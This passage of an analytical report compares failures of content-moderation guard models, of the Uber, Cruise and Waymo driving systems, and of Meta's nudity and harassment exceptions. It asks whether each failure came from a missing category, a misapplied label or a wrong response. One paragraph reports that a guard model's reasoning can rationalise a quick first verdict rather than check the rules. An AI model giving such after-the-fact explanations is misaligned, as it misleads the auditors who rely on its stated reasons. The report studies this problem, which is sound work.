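A policy could also state its purpose, for example to keep pornography off the platform without making health information harder to find. A capable model might then handle cases that nobody foresaw, which a fixed list of labels can't do. In Kaplow's terms, the platform would replace a rule with a standard. It would also give the model the kind of discretion that rules, in Schauer's account, are meant to withhold. PolicyShiftBench provides no evidence about how well stating a purpose works, because a program computes all its verdicts from explicit rules.

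### Speed, consistency and checking

Reasoning through a policy takes time. *SingGuard* reports 7.28 seconds per case in slow mode, which reasons before giving a verdict, and 0.43 seconds in fast mode, which gives the verdict and the broken rule without reasoning first. At those rates, a million posts would take about 84 days of processing time in slow mode and five days in fast mode. A hybrid mode gives a quick verdict and continues to the full reasoning only if its confidence is below a set level. It averages 0.67 seconds per case and keeps most of the accuracy gained from reasoning, scoring 73.8% on changed rules, compared with 74.2% in slow mode and 72.0% in fast mode.

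Reasoning before answering takes longer and doesn't always help. It raised the Policy Shift Score of Qwen3.5-35B, a general model, from 18.6 to 29.8, but increased the time per case from 0.12 seconds to 13. When Song and colleagues trained versions of their own model to reason, those versions did worse than the ones that answered immediately. Latency is therefore a serious objection to some policy-conditioned models but a minor one to others.

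A model's confidence can also become less reliable when the policy changes, which is a problem for any platform that sends doubtful cases to human reviewers. Pham and colleagues set a confidence threshold meant to let the model decide at least 80% of cases by itself. Without special training to keep its confidence accurate, the model decided only about 42% of cases on PolicyGuardBench and 41% on DynaBench. A platform with enough reviewers for a fifth of its cases would have had to review more than half. With the training, the model decided 78% and 76%.

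Changing human reviewers' instructions has similar effects. Meta's measured rate of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of content views to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflow, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. It is hard to keep either people or models consistent, but a platform can at least rerun a model on old cases after every edit.

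Written policies should make decisions easier to check, since the model can name the rule it applied, but its explanation may not reflect how it reached the verdict. The SingGuard team found that once a model had given a quick first verdict, its later reasoning could justify that verdict instead of checking the rules. They changed the training to weaken this effect, but an auditor reading a rule-by-rule explanation can't easily tell whether it came before or after the decision.

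Meta is also starting to use AI to measure how much violating content remains on its platforms. If the measuring system misapplied a rule in the same way as the enforcing system, the published figures would not reveal the mistake. To check for this, people would need to label a sample independently.

The method behind PolicyShiftBench suggests another way to make decisions checkable. A model could answer factual questions about each image, such as whether it shows nudity and whether it has a medical purpose, and a short program could turn the answers into a verdict. If the answers were right, editing the program would change the verdict in exactly the intended cases. This is close to Mandler's idea of combining several simple questions. The approach works only for distinctions that the existing questions cover, so a platform that wanted to treat surgical photographs differently from breast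 examinations would have to add a question and test whether the model could answer it.

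## Driving systems: was a category missing, or was the response wrong?

When a platform wrongly removes a post, outsiders usually can't tell whether a category was missing or the response was wrong. Crash investigations give better evidence because a driving system logs what it detected, what label it assigned and what it did next, often to a tenth of a second. Three US cases have records detailed enough to compare: a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a crash in San Francisco in 2023, and a series of incidents since 2025 in which Waymo's driverless taxis passed stopped school buses.

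### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself along a road in Tempe at about 45 mph, with one operator in the driver's seat. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to its *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber's software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. The label determined the object's goal, a guess about where such an object normally goes. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane usually got the goal of continuing along that lane. The software predicted the object's path from its goal and earlier positions, and adjusted the car's planned path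 if the two crossed.

The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other". It treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. It also assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict a crossing from the person's speed and direction if the label stayed "pedestrian" for long enough. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

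The log in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows how these rules worked together:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
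| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software always predicted that the pedestrian would either stand still or move along the next lane, so none of her predicted paths crossed the car's. She was walking steadily from left to right. At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer to the right of the supposedly motionless object, the side she was walking towards. That plan stopped working 0.3 seconds later, and the software did not detect an emergency until then.

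### Which fault it was

The software had a "pedestrian" label but never applied it to her, so the most obvious fault is a misapplied category. The software might not have needed the right label, though, to detect that she was crossing the road. Lidar had followed her for 1.3 seconds by the time the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane. A person walking at a normal pace covers nearly two metres in that time, so if the software had kept her earlier positions, they would have shown movement across the road.

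A car should slow down for a pedestrian, a cyclist or a deer that is about to enter its lane, so confusing the three does little harm at that moment, but confusing an unknown moving object with a stationary one can kill someone. Uber's residual category included both kinds of unknown object, and the system responded to both as if they were stationary. If coarseness is measured by the losses from wrong responses, the scheme therefore also lacked a necessary distinction.

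The software also had no goal for a person who crosses in the middle of a block, though it had one for a vehicle that keeps to its lane. The NTSB writes that the software never labelled her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and its design did not account for jaywalking. Elsewhere, the same report describes how the software could handle someone away from a crosswalk whom it had labelled as a pedestrian. The two passages are hard to reconcile, and it isn't clear whether her location affected her label or only the prediction based on it.

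### The second without braking

Recognising the emergency did not make the car brake. Uber defined an emergency as one that required braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, the software held back any braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

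If the car could still avoid the crash after the delay, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed. If it couldn't, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. In Tempe, the delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took hold of the steering wheel with 0.02 seconds left and braked after the car hit the woman.

A fixed response caused this part of the failure. By then the software had correctly detected an imminent collision, and a better label would not have changed what it did.

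The braking limits mattered as much as the delay. Braking could increase by only 5 m/s² each second, so reaching the maximum of 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds, and the car had 1.2 seconds left. By a rough calculation that ignores brake lag, braking immediately within those limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35. After the crash, Uber let braking build up four times as fast. With that change and the same maximum, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph, which is much more survivable.

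An earlier prediction of her path would have helped far more. The car was about 50 metres away when the software first labelled her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. By the same rough method, it needed about 42 metres to stop within the old limits, so the situation would not have counted as an emergency and the one-second delay would not have applied. A lag of only 0.4 seconds would have used up the other 8 metres, but most of the avoidable harm still seems to have come from the predicted path rather than the braking rule.

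The NTSB named a different probable cause. The operator was looking down at her phone, and investigators found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They also criticised Uber for failing to manage known limitations of its software, including its difficulty with people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber had recently cut the operators in each car from two to one. It also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other.

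Uber's design in effect sent hard cases to a person without alerting her that one had arrived, so it could work only if she watched the road all the time.

### What Uber changed

None of the repairs described by the NTSB adds an object class. Uber changed what the software did with the classes it had:

- It keeps an object's earlier positions when the label changes.
- It can give a pedestrian the goal of crossing in the middle of a block.
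- It brakes in an emergency without waiting, even if braking can only soften the impact.

Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on during automated driving and put a second operator back in the car. It removed the one-second delay in stages, shortening it first and checking for false alarms. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. At 45 mph a car has to react to things much further away, so this result is weak evidence that the delay had been unnecessary at the speed of the crash.

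Uber then simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version labelled the woman as a pedestrian when she was about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. It began braking more than four seconds before that impact and avoided the crash.

The simulation is encouraging but cannot show which repair made the difference. Uber ran it, and the software included changes beyond those listed. Most importantly, the new version got the label right, so the simulation did not show how the car would have behaved with the old, unstable labels. Running the new prediction software on the sequence of labels from 2018 would better test the decision to keep earlier positions. If the car still braked in time, it could tolerate a lot of mislabelling.

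### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, ran over her and stopped. A fraction of a second later it drove forward again and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise (2024) filed with California's Public Utilities Commission an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The investigation confirms that a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian, but it is mainly about what Cruise told regulators and leaves technical safety to engineers. Cruise also hired Exponent, an engineering firm, to find the technical cause. According to Cruise's summary of Exponent's findings, the taxi wrongly labelled the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over towards the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. An error in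 its map contributed, because the taxi was already in the outermost lane and had nowhere to pull over to.

The taxi therefore misapplied a category when it labelled the collision. Its object classes had worked well earlier. Exponent found that before the first collision the taxi had accurately detected, labelled and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car.

Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) combined the timelines in the two commissioned reports and found several further problems. When the taxi was 4.8 seconds from hitting the pedestrian, its predictions were consistent with the other car hitting her, but its software did not consider collisions between other road users. The software had labels for the car and the pedestrian but no label for the danger the car posed to her. The taxi stopped tracking her reliably two seconds before it hit her, and last labelled her correctly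 0.3 seconds before impact.

Cruise describes the taxi's collision with the pedestrian as unavoidable. Koopman disagrees, citing Exponent's finding that the taxi would have missed her if it had started braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. That would be demanding for a human driver, but companies claim fast reactions as an advantage of automated cars.

### Why the taxi drove on

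Labeling the collision correctly would probably have prevented the dragging, because the taxi would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. The response to a side impact was still questionable. Pulling over makes sense after a minor knock between cars because it clears the lane, and Cruise's taxis had already caused friction with the city by blocking traffic and emergency crews. But pulling over makes much less sense if a person may be under the car.

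Suppose blocking a lane carries a penalty of 1 and driving with someone trapped underneath carries a penalty of 10,000. Pulling over is the better choice only if the chance that someone is trapped is below about one in 10,000. The taxi had labelled something immediately in front of it as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the collision, so the chance was far higher than that, whichever side of the car the pedestrian had touched.

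The taxi waited only about a twentieth of a second before moving again. Koopman argues that it should at least have needed permission from Cruise's remote assistance staff. They connected to its video and audio within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but by then it was already pulling over. A rule that the taxi must stay still after any collision near a pedestrian until someone had looked would have worked even with the wrong label. The drawback would have been a briefly blocked lane after minor collisions.

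The taxi also had no effective way to recognise a trapped person. Koopman notes that the pedestrian's feet and lower legs stayed visible to a side camera, and that the software briefly detected them but didn't label or track them. The taxi finally stopped because a wheel was slipping, which it treated as a problem with its own movement. Without that check, it might have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

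Cruise and Uber had similar residual categories with opposite defaults, and Cruise's was safer. When the Cruise taxi lost track of the pedestrian, its software still detected something in the road ahead, treated it as a possible vulnerable road user and sent a command to brake. Uber's software predicted that an unknown object would stay where it was. Cruise's brake command came too late to help much, since the taxi sent it a quarter of a second before impact and had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her.

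Cruise updated its software and filed a recall in November 2023. Its summary says the update addressed "the underlying issues" but doesn't specify whether it changed the collision label, the response or both.

### A school bus that a person mislabelled

Waymo's school-bus incidents involve an object that is easy to name. U.S. drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm to let children on or off.

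On 12 January 2026, a Waymo taxi without passengers approached a school bus in Austin, Texas, from the opposite direction. The bus was picking up students, with its lights flashing and two stop arms out. The taxi was the first vehicle to stop. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the taxi then sent a remote worker in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and it drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

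The taxi's scheme contained the category it needed, but a person misapplied it, and the taxi switched from a safe response because of that person's answer. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the taxi moved, so drivers at the scene either made the same mistake or ignored the law.

Earlier examples of human review in a nudity filter assumed that reviewers make no errors. That assumption fails here, and even a small error rate can be serious. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 buses that trigger the prompt have active signals, and that remote workers answer correctly 98% of the time. They will wrongly answer "No" for 18 of the 900 and correctly answer "No" for 98 of the other 100, so about 16% of all "No" answers will be wrong.

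These numbers are invented, and Waymo's real ones may be much better. The calculation shows why a taxi shouldn't treat a single "No" as final when its sensors suggest otherwise. If the taxi required a "No" from two workers whose mistakes were independent, only about 0.4% of the double "No" answers would be wrong. But both workers would be looking at the same video, so they would often make the same mistakes and the benefit would be smaller.

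The prompt also combined two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off, and the NTSB doesn't say in its preliminary account which the worker meant. Asking separately about the vehicle and about its lights and stop arm would make a mistake easier to catch. If the taxi had already identified a school bus with confidence, it could send only the question about the lights and stop arm.

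### The recall had a different cause

Waymo had recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles a month before the January incident. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes another fault. (NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, regulates vehicle safety in the United States.)

In these earlier incidents, the taxi had recognised the school bus and was stopping or had stopped. But Waymo also designed its taxis to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. An August 2025 software release changed how the taxis predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes treated a taxi waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and the taxi drove on to get out of the way.

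Waymo's taxi correctly placed school buses in two categories, but the responses to those categories conflicted. One was to wait while children were getting on or off, and the other was to avoid blocking the bus. The taxi prioritised the wrong response, and Waymo fixed this by making the taxi stay still while the bus has its signals on. Better recognition of school buses would not have helped, because the taxi already recognised them.

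Waymo linked this behaviour to 12 citations dated between 25 September and 14 November 2025. It installed the fix on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, before formally announcing the recall. The fix came with other improvements around school buses, but its main change could not stop a remote worker from giving the wrong answer in January.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported that the school district in Austin had told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software. The district asked the company to keep its taxis away from schools during pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo refused and said its vehicles now did better than human drivers around school buses.

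The district's proposal would not have depended on any label. A taxi that isn't near a school at eight in the morning can't misread the signals of a bus outside the school, whether through a software fault or a remote worker's mistake. But the proposal would have reduced service at busy times, and it would not have covered school buses that stop on ordinary streets far from any school, as the one in January may have done.

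In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Schools have recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one Austin case, a taxi stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

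In its defence, Waymo says it has received no citations involving school buses since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). This may reflect a real improvement, but a citation requires somebody to record the violation and issue a ticket, and the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause when it published its preliminary report in March 2026. It is investigating the January incident along with similar ones in Austin. NHTSA's inquiry will also have to establish why incidents continued after the fix. If remote workers caused some and the taxis' software caused others, they need separate fixes, even though the school district would record them all as the same violation.

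### Which objects have a class

In all three cases the software had a class for the thing it needed to respond to. Driving software may lack classes for other things on the road. Public datasets, which researchers use to train and compare detectors, give an idea of which ones, but companies also have private data whose classes outsiders can't inspect.

KITTI, a widely used dataset from 2012, has labels for cars, vans, trucks, trams, pedestrians, seated people and cyclists, and a "misc" label for other objects. The 3D boxes in Waymo's open dataset use four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist and sign. Neither label set has a separate class for wheelchair users or animals.

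Later datasets are more detailed. nuScenes has 23 classes, including wheelchairs and animals, but its standard detection test uses only ten and leaves both out. A team that wants a good score on that test has no reason to train its detector to recognize either. Argoverse 2 has separate classes for wheelchairs, dogs and school buses.

Whether wheelchair users need a separate class depends on what the car does with the label. If the software classifies them as pedestrians and brakes for anyone in the road, the pedestrian class may be good enough. That class is too coarse if the software predicts that pedestrians will stay on the pavement, because a wheelchair user may have to travel along the road where a kerb has no ramp. The worst outcome is for the software to put the person in a residual category that it treats as stationary.

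Adding a class for wheelchair users doesn't guarantee that the detector will learn to recognise them. They appear in few street scenes, so a developer would have to look for examples or create them, as the makers of guard models do for rare harms. School buses are common in American cities and easy to recognise, but having a class for them was not enough to determine how Waymo's taxis should behave around them.

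### Detecting obstacles without naming them

A car can also avoid things without knowing what they are. One method, usually called occupancy prediction, divides the space around the car into small cells and uses lidar, radar or camera data to estimate whether each cell is occupied. Some systems also estimate how whatever is in each cell is moving. The car then plans a path through the empty cells and leaves a margin around anything moving.

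Such a system doesn't need to choose between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" before it reacts. In Tempe it could have detected an object about the size of a person moving sideways towards the car's lane. It can also help with objects nobody would think to list. The NTSB found that one of Uber's test cars had earlier hit a bent bicycle-lane post that stuck out into its lane. A list of classes is unlikely to include bent posts, but a car only has to detect that the space is occupied.

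The Cruise crash shows a limit of this approach. The taxi's software detected occupied space and tried to brake, but by then the pedestrian was almost touching the car. An obstacle detector reacts to where things are and how they are moving now. A label can help the car react sooner. For example, a child standing at the kerb and a post of the same height take up similar space, but only the child might step into the road.

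Detecting occupied space also doesn't show how bad a collision would be. An empty cardboard box and a concrete block may fill the same cells. If the car brakes hard for both, it risks being hit from behind when it could have safely driven over the box. Uber delayed emergency braking because of false alarms of this kind. A car can reduce the problem by slowing gently while an unknown object is still far away, which causes little disruption if the object turns out to be harmless.

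The two methods work well together if the obstacle detector overrides the classifier on whether a space is free. The car can use a label to become more cautious, for example by slowing near a child who is standing still, but it should not ignore something moving into its path because of a label or the lack of one. Uber's software did this when it labelled the woman "other" before she had reached the car's lane.

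### Detecting objects from a written description

Open-vocabulary detection labels objects without limiting the labels to a fixed list. A developer trains a model on many images paired with text, and the model learns to convert image regions and phrases into lists of numbers that can be compared. If the numbers for a region are close to those for "person in a wheelchair", the model gives the region that label. The developer can add a phrase without collecting new labelled examples, much as a platform can edit the text that a policy-conditioned guard model reads.

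The method makes it easier to add a category but doesn't fix the other two faults. A woman pushing a bicycle matches "person", "bicycle" and "person pushing a bicycle" to some degree, and the best match may change from one moment to the next. Software that discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed would fail as Uber's did, and a longer list of phrases would give it more labels to switch between.

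The developer also has to think of the right phrase and decide what the car should do when something matches it. A new label such as "person directing traffic" is of little use if the planning software has no rule for following that person's signals. Each phrase also needs testing on real scenes, because a model that recognises wheelchairs in clear photographs may miss one that is partly hidden behind a parked car at night.

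Some distinctions depend more on an object's state than on its type. A school bus with its signals on may differ from one with them off only by a few flashing lights, which a single video frame can miss. The phrase "school bus with active signals" already precisely describes what the car needs to find. Waymo's taxi sent those words to a person who could look at the scene, and the person still gave the wrong answer.

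## Moderation rules: do new exceptions reach the posts they were written for?

When a platform's rules prohibit posts that ought to stay up, the platform usually writes an exception that permits some of that content. The exception adds a distinction to the rules, but it protects a post only if whoever handles the post notices that it qualifies and has the authority to leave it up. Waymo's remote worker got one precise question wrong. Moderators have to apply vaguer wording to far more cases, and a classifier may remove a post before any of them see it.

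The public record of Meta's exceptions is unusually detailed because the Oversight Board publishes its reasoning about individual posts. The Board is funded by a trust that Meta created, but it operates independently and can overturn the company's decisions. It takes only a small selection of cases, so its decisions help explain how mistakes happen but are poor evidence of how often they do. It has returned several times to images about breast cancer and videos that condemn sexual harassment.

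### An exception that already existed

In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted a picture on Instagram about the signs of breast cancer. It contained eight photographs with short descriptions, and five of the photographs showed uncovered nipples. According to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, a classifier trained to find nudity removed the post without human involvement, and the user appealed. Meta, then called Facebook, restored the post in early December, after the Board had taken the case and the October breast cancer awareness campaign had ended.

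The Board overturned the removal in January 2021, but it didn't have to ask for a new exception because Facebook's Community Standards already allowed uncovered nipples in posts raising breast cancer awareness. The classifier had put the post in the wrong category.

The user would have had trouble finding the exception. The removal notice cited only Instagram's own Community Guidelines, which allowed photos of mastectomy scars and breastfeeding but didn't mention breast cancer awareness. Meta later added the exception to those guidelines. That helps people who want to know what they can post, but it was unlikely to change what the classifier removed, because the classifier was trained on posts that reviewers had already judged rather than on the text of the guidelines.

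The Oversight Board and Meta disagree about why the classifier failed. The Board wrote that Meta's systems didn't recognise the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese. Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity* denies this. According to Meta, people had been adding phrases such as "breast cancer" to other posts to get them past its systems, so it couldn't just tell the classifier to ignore every post containing those phrases. People therefore do use false medical captions like the one in the earlier nudity example, and Meta was already dealing with this tactic in 2021.

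Meta also explained that Instagram has far fewer posts about breast cancer than nude images that break its rules, which left the classifier with few examples of these posts to learn from. Makers of guard models face the same shortage with rare harms, but here the rare cases are the harmless ones.

### Fifteen more removals

In July 2021, Meta improved how Instagram uses text to identify posts about breast cancer. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that between 25 February and 27 March 2023, the change helped send 2,500 more posts to human reviewers, posts that the older system would have removed. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) cites a figure of 1,000 for 21 March to 18 April 2023. The periods overlap by a week, yet the first figure averages about 80 posts a day and the second about 35. Both may be correct if the number varied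 a lot from week to week, but neither source explains the difference.

Either figure shows that the change had some effect, but it is hard to tell how much because Meta didn't publish how many breast cancer posts its systems still removed. The change was a great success if they removed 100 in the same month, but a small one if they removed 10,000. The figures also include posts that went to reviewers, who may have removed some of them.

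Wrongful removals continued. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Breast Self Exam* (2024) describes one that came between the 2021 ruling and a larger group of cases from October and November 2024. In that group, 15 users in 11 countries appealed to the Board after Meta removed their posts about breast cancer:

- Six posts had illustrations of symptoms and encouraged people to check themselves.
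- Five showed mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos.
- Four had images with visible nipples and told the story of the person shown.

Meta's rules allowed all of the posts. When the Oversight Board raised the cases, Meta agreed that every removal had been a mistake and restored the posts. The Board does not say how many removals were automated, so the mistakes may have come from classifiers, reviewers or both. The removals of the six illustrated posts are the most surprising, since drawings of symptoms look much less like pornography than photographs do.

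### An audit and a right to human review

In 2021 the Oversight Board had asked Meta for two further safeguards. One was an ongoing audit of a representative sample of automated removals, so that Meta could reverse its mistakes and learn from them. The Board considers that Meta never addressed this request, because the company combined it with its answer about better detection and didn't discuss an audit.

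The Board's proposed audit would probably need a different design, because a representative sample would contain very few posts about breast cancer, just as OpenAI's random sample of prompts contained very few about self-harm. Meta could instead draw a separate sample of removed posts that mention breast cancer, which would include both the honest posts and the false captions that the classifier has to learn to tell apart.

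The other safeguard was a guarantee that a person would review any appeal against an automated nudity removal. Meta declined, saying people already review most of these appeals except when it lacks capacity. In 2021, Meta had tied that limit to the pandemic, but the version the Board quotes in 2025 mentions only capacity.

Meta also argued that automation can be useful for rechecking decisions, since it typically launches automated removals only when they are at least as accurate as human reviewers. That test is reasonable for nudity as a whole, but breast cancer posts are so rare that a classifier could pass it while getting every one of them wrong.

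Charities were still complaining in late 2026. *ADD YOUR NAME*, an open letter from the British charity Breast Cancer Now, says that during that October's awareness month Meta deleted posts by the charity, its supporters and other charities, or hid them behind a "sensitive content" screen. The letter gives no numbers, and a campaign has reasons to make the problem look large. The charity accepts that Meta's nudity policy already allows these posts, so it asks the company to enforce the policy sensibly and doesn't ask for a new exception.

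### A video that no exception covered

The harassment cases, by contrast, began with inadequate rules. In March 2022, an Instagram account that covers news from the perspective of Dalits, who are at the bottom of India's caste system, posted a video of a group of men sexually assaulting a woman. Her face wasn't visible and she was clothed. The caption called her a "tribal woman", meaning a member of one of India's indigenous peoples.

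Another user reported the video. Human reviewers removed it under Meta's policy on adult sexual exploitation, and Meta gave the account two strikes and barred it from starting live videos for 30 days. The Oversight Board agreed in *India sexual harassment video* (2022) that the video broke the policy as written, so the reviewers had applied the rule correctly. Meta recognised in the policy that people need to discuss sexual violence, and it let victims describe their experiences. But the policy prohibited real footage of non-consensual sexual touching without distinguishing people who posted it to condemn the assault from people who posted it for enjoyment.

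Meta restored the video only because one of its employees happened to see an Instagram post about the removal and reported it internally. A specialist team then used the newsworthiness allowance, a general power to leave up rule-breaking content when the public interest is strong enough. Ordinary reviewers can't use it, and Meta applied it only 68 times worldwide, across all its policies, in the year to June 2022.

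The Board asked Meta to add an exception to the exploitation policy. It would cover footage of non-consensual touching if the person posting it wanted to raise awareness, the victim wasn't identifiable, there was no nudity, and the context wasn't sensational. The exception would be escalation-only, which means ordinary reviewers and automated systems can't apply it and have to pass the post to a specialist team. The Board therefore also asked for guidance on when ordinary reviewers should escalate a post.

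There is a good reason to keep this decision away from ordinary reviewers. Suppose that leaving up a video that exposes a victim is ten times as bad as removing one that raises awareness. A reviewer should then leave a video up only if it is more than 91% likely not to expose the victim, and few reviewers could be that sure after a quick look. Even the Board's members disagreed about the Indian video. The majority thought nobody could identify the woman. A minority wanted the video removed because they thought local people might identify her, since news outlets in the area had covered the assault widely.

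### Over 15,000 posts in three months

Meta added the exception in May 2023. Meta's *Allowing More Social Discourse on Sexual Harassment* (2025) reports that between December 2024 and February 2025 the company identified over 15,000 posts that followed its rules and raised awareness of sexual harassment or abuse. About three quarters were on Facebook and the rest on Instagram.

The total is far larger than the 68 uses of the newsworthiness allowance in a year, but it combines the new exception with an older policy on written descriptions of harassment, and Meta didn't say how many posts fell under each. The total may be mostly text that Meta would have allowed before 2023. Meta does say that it includes some content it would previously have removed, so the exception did protect some posts.

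As with the breast cancer figures, Meta counted only its successes. The figure of 15,000 posts doesn't show how many others qualified for the exception but were removed anyway.

### Two videos filmed on buses

Two later removals show how this can happen. The Oversight Board's *Posts Condemning Bus Harassment* (2026) concerns videos that women filmed on public buses in India and Brazil. In both cases, people had reviewed the post, Meta's reviewers rejected the user's appeal, and Meta reversed its decision after the Board got involved. Meta removed the Indian video in December 2025. It announced that it had restored both in early May 2026, according to Meta's *Posts Condemning Bus Harassment* (2026).

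In the Indian video, a man reaches under a woman's shirt and she confronts him. She isn't identifiable, there is no nudity, and the caption praises her reaction and raises women's safety as an issue. A news organisation with more than 1.1 million followers posted it on Facebook. The post is almost exactly what the 2023 exception describes, and Meta eventually agreed that it met every condition.

Ordinary reviewers decided that the post broke the rules, and a further review agreed. The post then went to policy specialists, who also wanted it removed, and another reviewer confirmed the decision on appeal. In *Sexual Violence Awareness-Raising Posts Should Not Be Buried*, Board member Dad counts four rounds of human review.

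The fault was a misapplied category, but the wording of the exception probably contributed. It excludes posts with a "sensational context", a phrase the Oversight Board found Meta had not defined publicly or in its instructions to reviewers. Footage of a man groping a woman on a bus is inherently shocking. Without a definition, a reviewer could reasonably consider any such footage sensational, and the exception would then cover almost nothing. The vagueness can also lead reviewers to allow posts that the exception was meant to exclude. Pages can earn money from posts that provoke outrage, and a page that reposts footage of assaults for that purpose could present it as awareness-raising.

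### An exception limited to touching

The Brazilian video involves a more complicated mix of faults. It shows a man on a bus holding his genitals through his clothes while he looks at his phone. The woman next to him filmed it, and the user who posted it on Instagram added the bus route and the stop where he got off. The video had more than 150,000 views before Meta took it down.

The 2023 exception didn't apply to this post, because it covers only non-consensual sexual touching and the man was touching himself. The person who wrote it had the 2022 assault in mind and worded it too narrowly. The Oversight Board has asked Meta to extend the exception to "other forms of sexual violence".

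Meta's reviewers removed the video under a different part of the exploitation policy, which deals with "creepshots", or sexualised pictures taken in secret. Under the public version of this rule, Meta removes such images if the person sharing them intends to mock, sexualise or identify the person shown. The internal guidance was stricter about public masturbation, requiring reviewers to remove footage that mocks, sexualises or identifies someone even if the post condemns what he is doing.

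The Board concluded that this guidance required reviewers to remove the video. That is a little hard to reconcile with its finding that the video was not an attempt to identify the man. But his face was visible from the side, so a reviewer could easily have decided that the footage identified him, and under the guidance the woman's reason for filming would then have been irrelevant. A user who had read only the public rule would not have known this and could have received a strike for a post that seemed to be allowed.

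Meta restored the video under another rule, in its adult nudity policy, which allows adults to see sexual activity if only the outline of the body is visible through clothing. The video fits that description, but the rule has nothing to do with harassment. It would not cover a woman's video of a man exposing himself, even if she posted it for the same reason.

The nudity policy mentions awareness-raising in its introduction but has no exception that sets out which posts qualify. Meta told the Board that specialists could still allow such posts, for example as newsworthy. The Board had already judged that approach inadequate in 2022. Meta had fixed the problem in the policy where the Board found it but left a similar gap in the nudity policy.

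### A warning screen that limits a post's reach

Meta put both restored videos behind an age limit and a warning screen called "Mark as Sensitive". The Board supports these measures, because viewers can decide whether to watch and children don't see the footage. But the screen also automatically makes a post ineligible for recommendation, so Meta's systems no longer suggest it to people who don't follow the account.

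By then Meta had accepted that both posts were legitimate, and "sensitive" was a fair label for them. But the label always triggers both a warning and a reduced audience, and only the warning suits a post meant to reach the public. The Oversight Board wants Meta to separate the two, so that it can show the warning without reducing the audience.

Keeping sensitive posts out of recommendations has some advantages. People who see a recommended post haven't chosen to follow the account, and survivors of assault may not want such videos suggested to them, even behind a screen. Exclusion also weakens the incentive to post assaults for attention, much as leaving all nude images out of recommendations would remove the reason to add a false medical caption. If Meta separated the two responses, it would have to decide for each post or kind of post whether wide circulation does more good than harm.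 A reviewer who can tell that a post condemns harassment has most of the information needed to make that decision.

Users have less protection when Meta stops recommending a post than when it removes one. Dad points out that they can't appeal the decision and may not find out about it. A restored post can therefore look like a corrected mistake even though few people see it.

The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists a 2026 case in which Meta removed an educational video about the anatomy of the vulva and then restored it with the same "Mark as Sensitive" screen. Breast Cancer Now goes further than the Board and objects to the screen itself, arguing that educational nudity isn't sensitive. Separating the screen from recommendations would address only part of that complaint.

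### A slur that was in a different image
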